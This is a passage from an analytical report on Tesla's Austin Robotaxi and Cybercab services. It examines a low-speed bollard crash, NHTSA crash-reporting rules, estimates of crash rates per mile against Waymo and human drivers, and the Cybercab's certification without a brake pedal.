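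A more recent Waymo recall is closer to what happened in Austin. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing off a freeway lane and into an active construction area. In April, cars in Phoenix had driven past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones six times. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) said the software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

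That recall covered 3,871 cars. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it looked for the causes, and had not released the full software fix when it filed the report on 17 June. These failures were potentially much more dangerous than the Austin failure because the cars could enter construction zones at high speed.

Waymo's record is a good reason to doubt that lidar and a prior map would make a car respect every barrier. It is weaker evidence that a map would not have prevented the Austin crash. A stored map can easily be wrong about cones, which come and go, and gates, which open and close. A map is most useful for objects that are there every day, as the Austin posts were.

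### NHTSA's closed Tesla investigation

NHTSA has also investigated Tesla over low-speed collisions with bollards and gates, but that investigation covered Actually Smart Summon, not Robotaxi. Summon lets owners use a phone to call their car across a parking lot. It is a Level 2 system, so the owner is supposed to watch the car and stop it if necessary.

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) counted 159 incidents, including 97 crashes, in an estimated 2.6 million cars with Summon. Nobody was hurt. Owners had used the feature millions of times, and well under 1% of sessions led to an incident. The cars most often hit parking gates, neighbouring parked cars and short parking bollards.

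NHTSA attributed these crashes to the software or the owner failing to notice or respond to the surroundings. The phone app did not always give owners a full view around the car. The investigation therefore doesn't give a failure rate for the software by itself, much less for Robotaxis on public roads.

Tesla's fixes are more relevant. After two cars hit parked vehicles in snowy parking lots, Tesla released six software updates, four of which dealt with blocked cameras. In February 2025, after a car hit a gate arm at a garage exit, it added a more precise occupancy network. In November 2025, it added object detections from a separate neural network.

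That last update came about four weeks after Elluswamy's talk about a single network that no longer needed explicit perception. Tesla may build Summon differently from its road-driving software, although Elluswamy used the Summon clip with the geese as an example of what the end-to-end approach could do. Tesla evidently found a second way of detecting objects worth having, at least for parking lots.

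NHTSA closed the investigation on 3 April 2026 because incidents were rare and minor. It added that it had not ruled out a safety defect, so the decision doesn't establish that Tesla's Robotaxis are safe around bollards.

All six updates came out before the bollard crash, and before Tesla gave its first public rides without a monitor in January 2026. It is not publicly known whether the Robotaxi software included the same improvements. If it did, better detection of gates and other objects wasn't enough to keep the car from driving through the posts.

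## What do the mileage and crash records say about safety?

On Tesla's second-quarter earnings call on 22 July 2026, about four weeks before the bollard video appeared, Ashok Elluswamy said that Tesla's unsupervised cars had driven more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents", according to Compton. Tesla did not define "notable". Electrek quoted the company as calling the record "impeccable".

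The word matters because Tesla had already reported several crashes in those miles to NHTSA. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, described four reports for mid-May to mid-June. Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month*, described two more for the following month. These six reports match Motorhead's count of three driverless crashes in May and three in June.

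In four of the six crashes, another vehicle reversed or changed lanes into the Tesla. In the other two, the Tesla hit a fixed object, once a metal chain in Dallas and once the tree stump in Houston, where a remote operator was driving. Elluswamy's statement was probably true if "notable" means that somebody got hurt, but false if it includes a driverless car hitting something on its own.

### Which crashes Tesla must report

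NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to file these reports for certain crashes involving automated driving. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on 16 June 2025, six days before the Austin service opened, and still applied in 2026.

The order defines a crash as any physical impact with a road user or property that causes or allegedly causes any damage, injury or death. Tesla has to report a crash if it happened on a publicly accessible road and the automated system was engaged at any point from 30 seconds before the impact until the end of the crash. The reporting deadline depends on how serious the crash was.

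| Deadline | Crashes covered |
|---|---|
| Five days after the company learns of the crash | A death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an airbag deployment, a towed vehicle, or an impact with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user |
| The 15th of the following month | Other crashes with property damage likely to exceed $1,000 |
| The 15th of the following month | Crashes with less damage, if the automated car was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or an object |

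The $1,000 threshold therefore mostly exempts crashes in which someone else hits the automated car. Tesla need not report a crash if a driver bumps a waiting Robotaxi and does $600 of damage, but it must report one if the Robotaxi bumps a parked car and does the same damage. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that the agency wanted to filter out many of the minor knocks to stationary cars, which had been less useful to its investigations. NHTSA decided in May 2026 to keep the order unchanged.

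This rule affects any count of who was at fault, because it removes some crashes that other drivers caused but keeps nearly all crashes in which a Tesla hit something.

The reporting rule for driver-assistance systems covers only serious crashes. Tesla's Bay Area service uses such a system with an employee in the driver's seat, so a scraped bumper there would not normally appear in the data, although it would in Austin.

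### Did Tesla have to report the bollard crash?

| Condition | The bollard crash |
|---|---|
| Publicly accessible road | Yes |
| Automated system engaged in the last 30 seconds | Almost certainly, even if a remote operator took over at the end |
| Physical impact with property | Yes, with the plastic posts |
| Some damage, or an allegation of damage | Probably, but nobody has published an inspection |
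| More than $1,000 of damage, or a single-vehicle crash | Yes, because no other vehicle was involved |
| Tesla knew about it | Yes, by 18 August at the latest, if it saw the press coverage |

The only doubt is whether anything was damaged. A post that bent and sprang back without a mark might not count as damaged, and then the impact would not be a crash under the order. But a scuffed post or a scratched bumper would count as damage, whatever it cost to fix.

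Tesla's earlier reports also suggest that it should have reported this crash. It has told NHTSA about low-speed contact with thin chains and about a dog that ran into the road. NHTSA says it kept the definition of a crash broad so that companies would not have to make subjective judgements about what qualifies.

Media reports count as notice, even if the company has not verified them. If Tesla first learned of the crash from the coverage on 18 August, its report was due by 15 September. If Tesla had learned of it earlier from the car's data, the deadline could have been earlier.

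It is still unclear whether Tesla filed a report on the bollard crash. None of the six driverless crashes reported for May and June matches the video. Motorhead counted three more in July, nine in August and six in September, and the bollard crash could be among those. A matching report would describe an Austin Model Y that turned right and hit a fixed object at very low speed with a passenger aboard. The month could be earlier than August, because nobody has established when the ride took place.

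A missing report would not by itself prove that Tesla broke the rules, since Tesla might have concluded that there was no damage. But NHTSA says it checks media coverage for crashes that companies should have reported, and this crash received a lot of coverage.

### From nine reports to 43

Tesla's total has grown quickly, mostly because its fleet has.

| Crashes through | Total | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
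| November 2025 | 9 | Electrek |
| January 2026 | 14 | Bloomberg |
| Mid-May 2026 | 17 | Asianet Newsable |
| September 2026 | 43 | Motorhead |

The first figure comes from Electrek's *Tesla's own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans*, and the second from Bloomberg's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Asianet Newsable reported the count of 17 in June, before the new batch that Walford described.

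Motorhead counted 19 of the 43 crashes in cars with safety monitors and 24 in cars without. All 24 happened in or after May 2026, including 15 in August and September.

For months it was hard to tell what had happened in any of these crashes. The order lets companies claim confidentiality for three parts of a report: the software version, whether the car was within its intended operating conditions, and the written narrative. Tesla withheld the narratives, so outsiders had little more than the speed, the location and a few coded fields.

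That caused mistakes, such as Electrek's listing of one September 2025 crash as "Rear collision while backing (6 mph)", which suggests that the Tesla reversed into something. In Tesla's narrative of what is probably the same crash, the Tesla was driving forwards in a parking lot while another car reversed towards it.

NHTSA released the narratives of the older crashes in May 2026. Platform Aeronaut, the site that copies official records, includes these eight from Austin, all from the period when monitors were aboard.

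| Date | Tesla's speed | What happened | Platform Aeronaut's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 0 mph | An SUV crept forward at a red light and rear-ended the Tesla | *Report 13781-11507* |
| September 2025 | 6 mph | A car reversed towards the Tesla in a parking lot | *Report 13781-11784* |
| September 2025 | 27 mph | A dog ran into an intersection as the Tesla approached a green light | *Report 13781-11787* |
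| October 2025 | 18 mph | The Tesla's side mirror met the hitch of a parked trailer that stuck out into the street | *Report 13781-11986* |
| November 2025 | 0 mph | A motor scooter hit the Tesla from behind at a red light | *Report 13781-13237* |
| January 2026 | 4 mph | The Tesla made contact while squeezing between a parked tow truck and a parked car | *Report 13781-13644* |
| January 2026 | 0 mph | A city bus clipped the stopped Tesla | *Report 13781-13648* |
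| March 2026 | 0 mph | A car rear-ended the Tesla as it waited to turn left | *Report 13781-14631* |

Including the Austin chain and the two remote-driving crashes, that makes 11 of the first 17 crashes. The Tesla was standing still in four of the 11. In five, it hit a fixed or parked object, twice with a remote operator driving. Fault is harder to assign in the crashes involving the dog and the reversing car. The other six of the 17 include a collision with a cyclist, for which Electrek's list gives no cause.

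Alvarez concluded that in the crashes on record, another driver typically hit the Robotaxi. That fits the six driverless crashes of May and June better than the earlier ones, in which another driver hit the Robotaxi closer to half the time.

NHTSA has said that automated driving can contribute to a crash even when the car is stationary. In May 2026, a Robotaxi in Austin followed a construction truck into a stretch of street narrowed by parked cars. The truck stopped abruptly, the Tesla stopped behind it, and the truck reversed into the Tesla's front, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-15400*. The truck driver should have looked, but a more cautious driver in the Tesla's position might have waited for the truck to clear the gap before following.

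The June crash is much easier to judge, because it is hard to see what the Tesla could have done differently. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-15809* describes a Tesla waiting at a red arrow in a left-turn lane. An SUV behind it pulled out to the right, hit a passing car and then hit the Tesla.

Assigning fault requires examining each crash individually. NHTSA (2026) examined each of 1,493 automated-driving crashes between July 2021 and June 2025, using the narratives and the damaged areas of the cars to classify each one by type. Nobody has published a comparable analysis of Tesla's 24 driverless crashes.

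### A chain and a pothole in Dallas

In June 2026, before the bollard crash, Tesla submitted a report of a similar collision. Its coded fields show a Model Y hitting a fixed object while turning right, with "None" listed as the driver or operator.

The details rule that out. According to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-15399* (2026), this was the chain crash in Dallas on an afternoon in May. The car was turning into a parking lot at 5 mph with no passengers aboard.

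An entry of "None" does not rule out a remote operator, as the January barricade crash showed. Here it is probably accurate, because Tesla's narrative attributed the turn to the automated system and did not mention an operator. Tesla did identify an operator in the Houston report from the same batch.

By the time Elluswamy spoke, Tesla had told NHTSA that a driverless car had turned into a closed entrance and hit the barrier. Nobody was hurt and the damage was presumably small. This was the second such crash, after the one in Austin in September 2025. The latest crash is hard to reconcile with an "impeccable" record, though a company could reasonably leave it out of a list of injuries.

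The second Dallas report, from September 2026, appears in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*. A Robotaxi with two riders drove over a pothole near a work zone at about 29 mph. One rider later alleged they had sought medical care, and Tesla filed the crash as a minor injury with hospitalisation.

This is probably the driverless crash that Motorhead described as involving an injury "that required hospitalization". But the narrative does not identify an injury, and a person can seek medical care without being admitted to hospital. Tesla still had good reason to report the crash as it did, because the order applies to alleged facts as well as verified ones.

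Comparisons with human drivers can be misleading because crash statistics seldom include a human taxi driver hitting a pothole, even if a passenger complains of a sore neck the next day.

### What 380,000 miles can prove

Even if Tesla was right that there were no notable incidents, the true incident rate could still be well above zero, because rare events often don't happen over a short distance.

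Zero incidents in 380,000 miles is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as 3 per 380,000 miles, or about one per 127,000 miles. This limit comes from the rule of three, which also set the limit for McKanna's 170 rides.

A single incident changes the limit a good deal. If a fleet averages λ incidents over that distance, the chance of at most one is e^(−λ) × (1 + λ), which falls to 5% when λ is about 4.74. The true rate could then be as high as one per 80,000 miles.

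| What counts as an incident | Number | Simple estimate | Highest rate compatible with the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Notable" incidents, as Tesla counts them | 0 | None | 1 per 127,000 miles |
| One incident of any kind | 1 | 1 per 380,000 miles | 1 per 80,000 miles |
| The car hit a fixed object (May and June) | 2 | 1 per 190,000 miles | 1 per 60,000 miles |
| All driverless crashes reported for May and June | 6 | 1 per 63,000 miles | 1 per 32,000 miles |

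The right-hand column shows limits rather than estimates, so the real rate may be much lower. But the record is too short to rule out one notable incident every 127,000 miles, so it doesn't support "impeccable" as a claim about future rides.

The calculation also assumes that each mile carried the same risk, but Tesla kept updating its software, and in June it more than doubled the Austin service area and added a highway. Many of the 380,000 miles were driven in a smaller, more familiar area than the one the cars covered by August.

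Alvarez's headline reported a month without a crash that Tesla caused. That was good news, but by the same reasoning it is weak evidence that the cars are safe. Tesla's unsupervised cars had been averaging about 2,100 miles a day, or 63,000 a month. Even if they hit a fixed object once every 190,000 miles on average, they would get through about seven months in ten without hitting one.

### After one million miles

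If there were no notable incidents in the one million miles that Tesla announced on 3 September, the limit would have improved to one incident per 334,000 miles. By the end of September, the total was nearly 2 million miles.

Reported crashes increased too, and Motorhead argued that they were rising faster than the miles. Tesla's own mileage figures suggest that the miles were rising faster. Tesla has published only a few totals, so the monthly figures below are estimates that assume steady driving between them.

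| Period in 2026 | Driverless crashes | Unsupervised miles, estimated | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 January to 31 July | 9 | 510,000 | 57,000 |
| August | 9 | 450,000 | 50,000 |
| September | 6 | 1,030,000 | 170,000 |
| Whole period | 24 | 2,000,000 | 83,000 |

August was slightly worse than the months before it, but with nine crashes in each period the difference means nothing. September looks much better.

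That improvement may not be real. Cybercabs began carrying passengers in September and drove some of the miles, but it isn't clear whether Motorhead's count includes their crashes. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) puts the number of Cybercab crashes at eight in the first two months. If four of them happened in September and are missing from the count, that month's figure worsens to about one crash per 100,000 miles. Tesla's July mileage total also covered only paid miles. If the later totals include empty driving, part of the apparent growth in mileage comes from that change in counting.

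Allowing only for chance, the true rate for the whole period could be from roughly one crash per 56,000 miles to one per 130,000. This range is wide, but it is far more informative than a count of zero incidents with no definition of "incident".

Motorhead's count includes one driverless crash with an injury in nearly 2 million miles. The cars haven't driven far enough to establish how often such crashes happen. The true rate could be as high as one per 420,000 miles or many times lower.

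### Where "four times worse than humans" comes from

In early 2026, several outlets reported that Tesla's Robotaxis crashed three to nearly ten times as often as human drivers. Their estimates differed even though they used almost the same crash reports.

The best-known claim is that Tesla's Robotaxis are "four times worse" than human drivers. Fortune (2026) divided an estimated 800,000 miles by the 14 crashes through January and got one crash per 57,000 miles. EVXL's *Tesla's Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) compared that with Tesla's own benchmark of one minor collision per 229,000 miles, which gives a ratio of 4.0.

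TechSpot used the earlier count of nine Robotaxi crashes in about 500,000 miles, or one per 55,000 miles. It said human drivers average one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, which would make Tesla's crash rate nine times the human rate. It also gave a human average of one crash per 200,000 miles, adjusted for crashes not reported to the police, which would lower the ratio to 3.6.

The mileage is just as uncertain. TechSpot gave 500,000 miles through November 2025, while Fortune reported about 700,000 paid miles through the same month, perhaps because Fortune's figure included the Bay Area. With Fortune's figure, the same nine crashes come to one per 78,000 miles.

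Dividing all the crashes by paid miles alone overstates the Robotaxis' crash rate. The cars also drive without passengers, on the way to a booking or a charger, and the crash total includes crashes on those trips. Several of Tesla's reports are about cars with no passengers aboard.

The table shows how far the ratio for the 14 crashes can move.

| Method | Miles per Tesla crash | Miles per human crash | Ratio |
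|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's benchmark for minor collisions | 57,000 | 229,000 | 4.0 |
| Police-reported human crashes | 57,000 | 500,000 | 8.8 |
| Human crashes adjusted for underreporting | 57,000 | 200,000 | 3.5 |
| Tesla's benchmark, if a third of all driving was unpaid | 86,000 | 229,000 | 2.7 |
| Police-reported crashes on both sides, if police would have recorded 3 of the 14 | 267,000 | 500,000 | 1.9 |

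The last two rows are illustrative, because nobody has published the share of empty driving or checked which of the 14 crashes would have led to a police report. But only the last row tries to count the same kind of event for Tesla and for human drivers. Tesla must report a clipped mirror or a chain hit at 5 mph, whereas most human drivers would drive on.

The ratio of 4.0 is also uncertain because chance has a large effect on a count as small as 14 crashes. The true ratio could be anywhere from about 2.2 to 6.7, and that range doesn't account for disagreements over definitions or mileage.

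None of this shows that the early Robotaxis were as safe as human drivers. Every ratio in the table is above one, and, as Electrek fairly pointed out in its headline, all 14 of those cars had an employee aboard to prevent crashes. Without these monitors, the same software might have crashed more. The evidence suggests that the monitored cars had more minor crashes than human drivers, but it isn't good enough to say how many times more.

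The ratio also doesn't apply to the unsupervised cars operating in August, which ran newer software. They had one reported crash per 83,000 miles overall, which is better than one per 57,000, though the ranges overlap. Their rate is 2.8 times Tesla's benchmark of one per 229,000 miles, but the two figures again count different kinds of events.

### Tesla and Waymo under the same order

Waymo is a better comparison in one respect, because it reports crashes to NHTSA under the same definitions as Tesla. For June 2026, Alvarez found two reports from Tesla and 46 monthly reports from Waymo, plus 22 five-day reports that Waymo submitted in July.

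Without mileage, those numbers are very weak evidence about safety. Waymo had nearly 3,900 vehicles and gave more than 500,000 paid rides a week, while Robotaxi Tracker listed 196 Teslas in Texas and Florida in mid-August. NHTSA does not collect mileage under the order and warns that it did not design the programme for "apples-to-apples" comparisons.

A rough estimate assumes that Waymo gives 500,000 rides a week, or about 2.1 million a month. If the average ride is five miles, its 68 reports come to one per 160,000 paid miles, about half Tesla's rate over the whole period to September. If the average is three miles, Waymo's rate is one per 95,000 miles, close to Tesla's. Some of the 22 five-day reports may also describe crashes in July. Waymo probably has fewer reported crashes per mile, but this evidence isn't enough to determine how many fewer.

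The two companies also drive in different places. A car in central San Francisco encounters more cyclists and double-parked vans than one in a Texas suburb, so even an accurately measured difference in crash rates could be partly due to the streets.

Walford reported a Hunter College analysis that found Waymo's rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths was 1.5 times that of New York City's for-hire drivers, and more than three times in the San Francisco Bay Area. Serious injuries are a better measure than minor collisions because companies and police are both likely to record them. But the analysis compared Waymo's cars in other cities with human drivers in New York, where heavy traffic keeps speeds low and probably makes severe crashes rarer per mile.

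One alleged trip for medical care in nearly 2 million miles is too little data to rank Tesla's small unsupervised fleet against Waymo or human drivers.

### Mistakes that leave no crash report

The order covers only incidents with a physical impact, so a car can drive badly for months without adding to the data. In September 2026, someone petitioned NHTSA to investigate Robotaxis for speeding in active school zones and included links to three videos. NHTSA opened a review of the petition on 9 October, which covers an estimated 1,000 Model Ys and Cybercabs and lists no crashes.

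When commenters suggested that companies should also report near misses, NHTSA declined to require it because of the extra work for the companies. To learn about near misses, it relies on complaints and media reports, which for Tesla come largely from the small group of passengers who film their rides.

The Austin car's early turn into the closed triangle belongs in the same category. If the gap between the posts had been slightly wider, the car would have driven out without touching them, and Tesla would have had no crash to report.

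## What is the Cybercab, and how did it reach public roads?

The Cybercab is a two-seat electric car with no steering wheel or pedals, which Tesla designed as a driverless taxi. Tesla had been testing it on Austin's roads since at least the start of July 2026, and opened it to the public there on 4 September, 18 days after the bollard video appeared. By late November, Tesla had registered more than a thousand Cybercabs in Texas. NHTSA has been asking since September how a car without a brake pedal can meet federal rules that require one, and Tesla marked its whole answer confidential.

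### Inside the car

The Cybercab has two seats, and passengers can use both because neither is a driver's seat, according to Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide*. The car has a trunk for larger items but no glove box, and the hood doesn't open. According to EVwire, the seat belts are motorised and the butterfly doors open by themselves when the car detects the passenger's phone.

Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* tells fire and ambulance crews to look for a gold car with light bars and large wheel covers. The Cybercab has cameras on the front fenders and no side mirrors.

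Tesla (2026) gave the technical details in its application to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which certifies emissions and range but not crash safety. The car weighs 3,113 pounds (about 1,410 kg), and a single 219-horsepower motor drives the front wheels. The weight limit leaves 617 pounds (280 kg) for two people and their luggage. The listed voltage and capacity imply a battery of about 48 kilowatt-hours, which is small for a modern electric car. In a laboratory test in April, the Cybercab still covered 418 miles on the city cycle and 375 on the highway cycle. Official range figures are usually well below these raw results, but cutting the city figure by 30% would still leave about 290 miles, well above the 172 miles a day that Tesla's cars in Texas seem to have averaged in August.

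Cybercabs and Model Ys operate in the same ride-hailing service, and both drive with cameras and no lidar. Carscoops reported that the Cybercab has an upgraded version of Tesla's AI4 driving computer with more memory. The extra memory could let Tesla run a larger neural network, but Carscoops rightly left open whether the car would drive better.

### How a passenger stops it

A Stop button sits between the dome lights. According to Tesla, pressing it makes an immediate request to pull over, ends the ride and connects the passenger to Robotaxi Support. Passengers are supposed to use it only in an emergency.

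After a passenger presses the button, the software still chooses where to stop and controls the steering and braking. When the Austin service opened in 2025, Model Y passengers also had a button for stopping in the lane, but Tesla's description of the Cybercab's button mentions only pulling over. A frightened Model Y passenger could also try to reach the pedals, although Tesla doesn't expect anyone to do so.

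Potter's *Jeremy Clarkson Exposes Alarming Flaws During Tesla Cybercab Ride* summarises the broadcaster's *Sunday Times* column about booking two Cybercabs in Texas. One stopped around the corner from the pickup point while its onboard assistant said it was moving. The other reportedly ran red lights and braked hard for obstacles that weren't there. At the destination it kept going, saying it was looking for a safe place to pull over, and passed several places that Clarkson thought were fine.

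This account comes from one passenger, who reviews cars for entertainment, and Potter doesn't mention whether Clarkson pressed the Stop button. The car is also supposed to look for a safe place to stop, since stopping in a traffic lane can be worse than driving on for another minute. But the software may classify far fewer places as safe than the passenger would, and a Cybercab passenger can't overrule it.

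According to Tesla's guide, as quoted by The Autopian, a Cybercab should also detect an emergency vehicle following it with lights and sirens on, then park at the first safe location, avoiding private driveways if it can. This may take some time on a highway.

### Moving a stuck car

When a Model Y gets stuck, a Tesla employee or a police officer can get in and drive it away. Nobody can drive a Cybercab in the usual way, so remote help matters more. Tesla said in a letter to Senator Markey that remote driving was limited to 10 mph, but it wrote the letter before the Cybercab entered service, and it is not clear whether the same limit applies to the Cybercab.

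It does seem possible to drive the car from inside. Jalopnik's *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick* reported that two riders, Matthew Skrzypczak and David Moss, had found a hidden screen with a grey box in the bottom left corner that looked like a touch joystick. Neither could move the car with it. TechSpot suggested that it was meant for moving cars in depots and parking lots, or when they were blocked in, but Tesla had not publicly discussed the feature. If that is its purpose, locking it during rides makes sense.

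Gizmodo, quoting Tesla's guide, reported that crews at an accident can quickly push a Cybercab off the road by hand if it still has low-voltage power and there is little risk of fire or of exposed high-voltage parts. They turn the car by pushing on the front wheels. Pushing a car that isn't in Neutral or Tow Mode can overheat the motor, and exposed parts may cause an electric shock. Crews could therefore have trouble clearing a Cybercab that has lost power and is blocking a junction.

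### From road tests to public rides

*Elon Musk’s Driverless Cybercab Finally Hits Public Roads* (Curry, 2026) reported on 1 July that Tesla was testing the Cybercab in Austin, and included a Tesla post about a driverless Cybercab on a public road. The report came out nearly seven weeks before the bollard video appeared, but it may not have been before the crash itself, whose date is unknown. Some of the August coverage made it sound as if the car had not yet been on public roads. TechRadar wrote in its headline that the crash had come to light just as Tesla was getting the Cybercab ready for them.

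In August, Tesla gave its employees rides in the Cybercab on private roads, according to Carscoops, which was relaying another report. The July tests on public roads were probably meant to check the driving, while the employee trial could also show whether people managed to book a ride, open the doors and get out at the right place. The Cybercab was not yet in public service in late August.

Tesla launched the Cybercab in Austin on Thursday, 3 September. Fortune reported that dozens of the cars went onto the city's streets, while NHTSA described "a small number". The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that an invitation-only event was planned for later that day. TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* called the launch quiet and noted that Musk didn't attend. Members of the public could ride from the next day.

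Reports differ on where the cars could go. EVwire wrote that rides were available across Tesla's full Texas service area, whereas Fortune described limited parts of Austin. The cars could not use highways at first, which could make trips within the service area impractical. *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour* (Lambert, 2026) describes how one rider's trip to the Domain, a shopping district in north Austin, took 70 minutes instead of 10 for this reason.

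Cybercabs also stopped running at 11 p.m. in the early weeks. By mid-November Tesla had dropped that curfew, according to Loynds, but Austin was still the only city with driverless Cybercabs. The Model Ys ran in more cities, and Potter reported that Fort Worth and San Antonio had joined the Robotaxi service earlier that month.

### Certifying a car without a brake pedal

US carmakers can sell a new design without prior government approval. NHTSA sets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, each company certifies that its own cars meet them, and the agency can check afterwards. Most of these standards were written when every car had a human driver.

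Tesla told NHTSA that it had certified the Cybercab as meeting all *applicable* standards, according to the agency's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Tesla's case may depend on the word "applicable". The Cybercab has no foot control, but the braking standard states that "the service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control," as Rivers (2026) pointed out in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*. NHTSA has also asked about mirrors and about turn signals that cancel when the steering wheel turns back.

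Tesla could argue that such rules don't apply to a car that does all the driving itself. A foot pedal lets a driver brake, and a Cybercab has no driver. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, expected this to be the core of Tesla's defence, and NHTSA has asked Tesla which standards it thinks don't apply.

This is a reasonable argument about the rule's purpose, but NHTSA's current work weakens it. The agency has begun work on eight rule changes, including changes to the standards on brake pedals, windscreen wipers, lighting and mirrors. There would be less need for these changes if the standards already exempted driverless cars. Tesla could reply that the agency is only removing doubt, but NHTSA says the existing standards remain in force until it finishes, so Tesla can't rely on the new rules yet.

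Tesla may instead have fitted temporary controls for the certification tests and then removed them. NHTSA seems to have considered this, because its opening document describes the cars as lacking "permanently attached" manual controls, and the agency later asked Tesla whether it had used temporary ones. Tesla does have Cybercabs with steering wheels and pedals, which its test drivers use. Rivers noted that removing the controls could break a different rule, which bars carmakers from disabling required safety equipment.

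### The exemption Tesla didn't seek

A company can instead ask NHTSA to exempt its cars from particular requirements. Zoox did so for a vehicle that, like the Cybercab, has no manual controls. In March, NHTSA (2026) asked for public comments on Zoox's petition, which covered requirements in eight of the standards. The agency approved the petition in July, according to *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (Stan, 2026).

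Zoox certified its own vehicle without an exemption in 2022, as Tesla is doing now, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026). NHTSA opened an investigation, and after about two years of stalemate Zoox agreed to apply for an exemption.

An exemption limits a company to 2,500 vehicles a year, and Musk wants to build Cybercabs by the millions. Tesla would soon reach the cap even at its current pace. It had 45 Cybercabs registered in Texas at the end of August and 1,107 by late November, an increase of about 12 a day, or more than 4,000 a year in one state.

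Tesla may also expect a friendlier regulator than Zoox had in 2022. According to Axios, Lars Moravy, a senior Tesla engineer, told investors that the company had "a great relationship" with NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, and had been open with the agency about the Cybercab for years. Morrison said NHTSA supported automated vehicles but had to make sure companies followed all its laws.

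### An audit and a confidential answer

NHTSA opened its investigation, which it calls an audit query, on 3 September, the day of the launch. The agency is examining the process and technical data behind Tesla's certification, including how much Tesla relied on treating standards as not applicable.

A week later the agency issued a Special Order, a legal demand with 21 requests that Tesla had to answer under oath. Lambert put the penalty for incomplete or untruthful answers at up to $139 million. Federal law forbids a company from certifying a car if, using reasonable care, it would have reason to know the certificate was materially false or misleading.

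The original deadline was 30 September. Tesla asked for eight more weeks, and NHTSA gave it until 30 October. Rivers found that Tesla's public reply was a single sentence describing the entire file as confidential business information. NHTSA can presumably read the full answers, but outsiders can't tell whether Tesla relied on temporary pedals, on its reading of the word "applicable", or on something else.

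The audit didn't take the cars off the road. It concerns standards that deal mainly with equipment and how it performs, not how well the cars drive themselves. Tesla could prevail in the audit and still have software that misreads a street corner. The Model Y hit the bollards even though it had a steering wheel, a brake pedal and mirrors.

### How many Cybercabs?

On 10 October, Tesla said it had more than 300 Cybercabs in Austin. The Texas register then listed 319 statewide. Both figures can be right if at least 94% of the registered cars were in Austin, which is plausible because no other city had driverless Cybercab rides. Tesla's figure doesn't show how many were carrying passengers, and by late November riders had logged fewer than half of the registered Cybercabs.

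Texas does not publish registration totals by model, so even the registered totals are not fully official. Potter explained that the people who copy the state's records identify Cybercabs from patterns in the vehicle identification numbers. This probably works well, since manufacturers normally encode the model in the number, but a mistake would shift cars between the Cybercab and Model Y counts.

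In early September, NHTSA estimated that its audit covered 1,000 Cybercabs, but Texas had registered only 45 by then. Stan wrote that Tesla had certified up to 1,000, so the estimate probably includes cars that Tesla had built or was about to build but had not yet registered in Texas.

### Eight crashes in two months

By mid-November, Tesla had reported eight Cybercab crashes to NHTSA. Four involved driverless cars in Austin, according to Loynds's summary of Electrek's count. The other four involved cars with a human supervisor, a steering wheel and pedals, in Austin, Philadelphia, Tampa and Lehi, Utah.

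Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, a Turkish report on the same crashes, gives speeds of no more than about 8 km/h (5 mph) for all four driverless crashes, so these are probably the four low-speed incidents that Loynds describes.

| What happened | Cybercab's speed | Who seems to have been at fault |
|---|---|---|
| The Cybercab hit a pothole | 5 mph | Unclear; the road was at least partly to blame |
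| Another car hit the Cybercab in a parking lot | Not given | Probably the other driver |
| Another vehicle rear-ended the Cybercab in traffic | Not given | Probably the other driver |
| The Cybercab crossed a sidewalk and drove off the kerb | 3 mph | The Cybercab, or a remote operator if one was involved |

The judgements in the last column are based on one-line descriptions, and fuller accounts could change them. For example, a car that brakes for no reason shares the blame when someone hits it from behind.

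The supervised cars were in faster crashes. The one in Lehi hit an SUV at 11 mph, and nobody went to hospital. Another Cybercab and a passenger car collided at 53 mph, apparently in Florida, and Tesla listed the injuries as "unknown". A supervisor's presence doesn't make these crashes irrelevant to the driverless service, but it is hard to learn much about the software from them without knowing whether the supervisor or the software was steering.

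The two accounts disagree about injuries. Loynds mentions an Austin crash at 5 mph that caused a minor injury and involved a hospital. Webtekno reports that both crashes with injuries happened during higher-speed runs with a test driver. They could be describing the same event if the 5 mph crash involved Austin's supervised car and Webtekno was imprecise about the speed. Or somebody may have been hurt in a driverless Cybercab, perhaps the one that hit the pothole. An injured taxi passenger would be a much worse sign for the service than an injured test driver.

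In October a Reddit user posted photographs of a Cybercab in Philadelphia that had lost its whole driver-side door panel. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla Cybercab loses its entire door panel in a Philadelphia crash* that it was unknown who was at fault, and that Tesla had no permit to run robotaxis in the city. Loynds refers to two incidents in the Philadelphia area but includes only one Philadelphia crash in the breakdown of the eight, so it isn't clear whether the eight include the photographed car.

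Without a separate mileage figure for Cybercabs, the eight crashes don't show whether Cybercabs crash more often than Tesla's Model Ys. Dividing all eight by the driverless miles would be especially misleading, since half involved cars with supervisors.

### Did any of them resemble the bollard crash?

The crash on the sidewalk is the most similar, because in both cases the car was somewhere it shouldn't have been and crossed the edge of that area at about walking pace.

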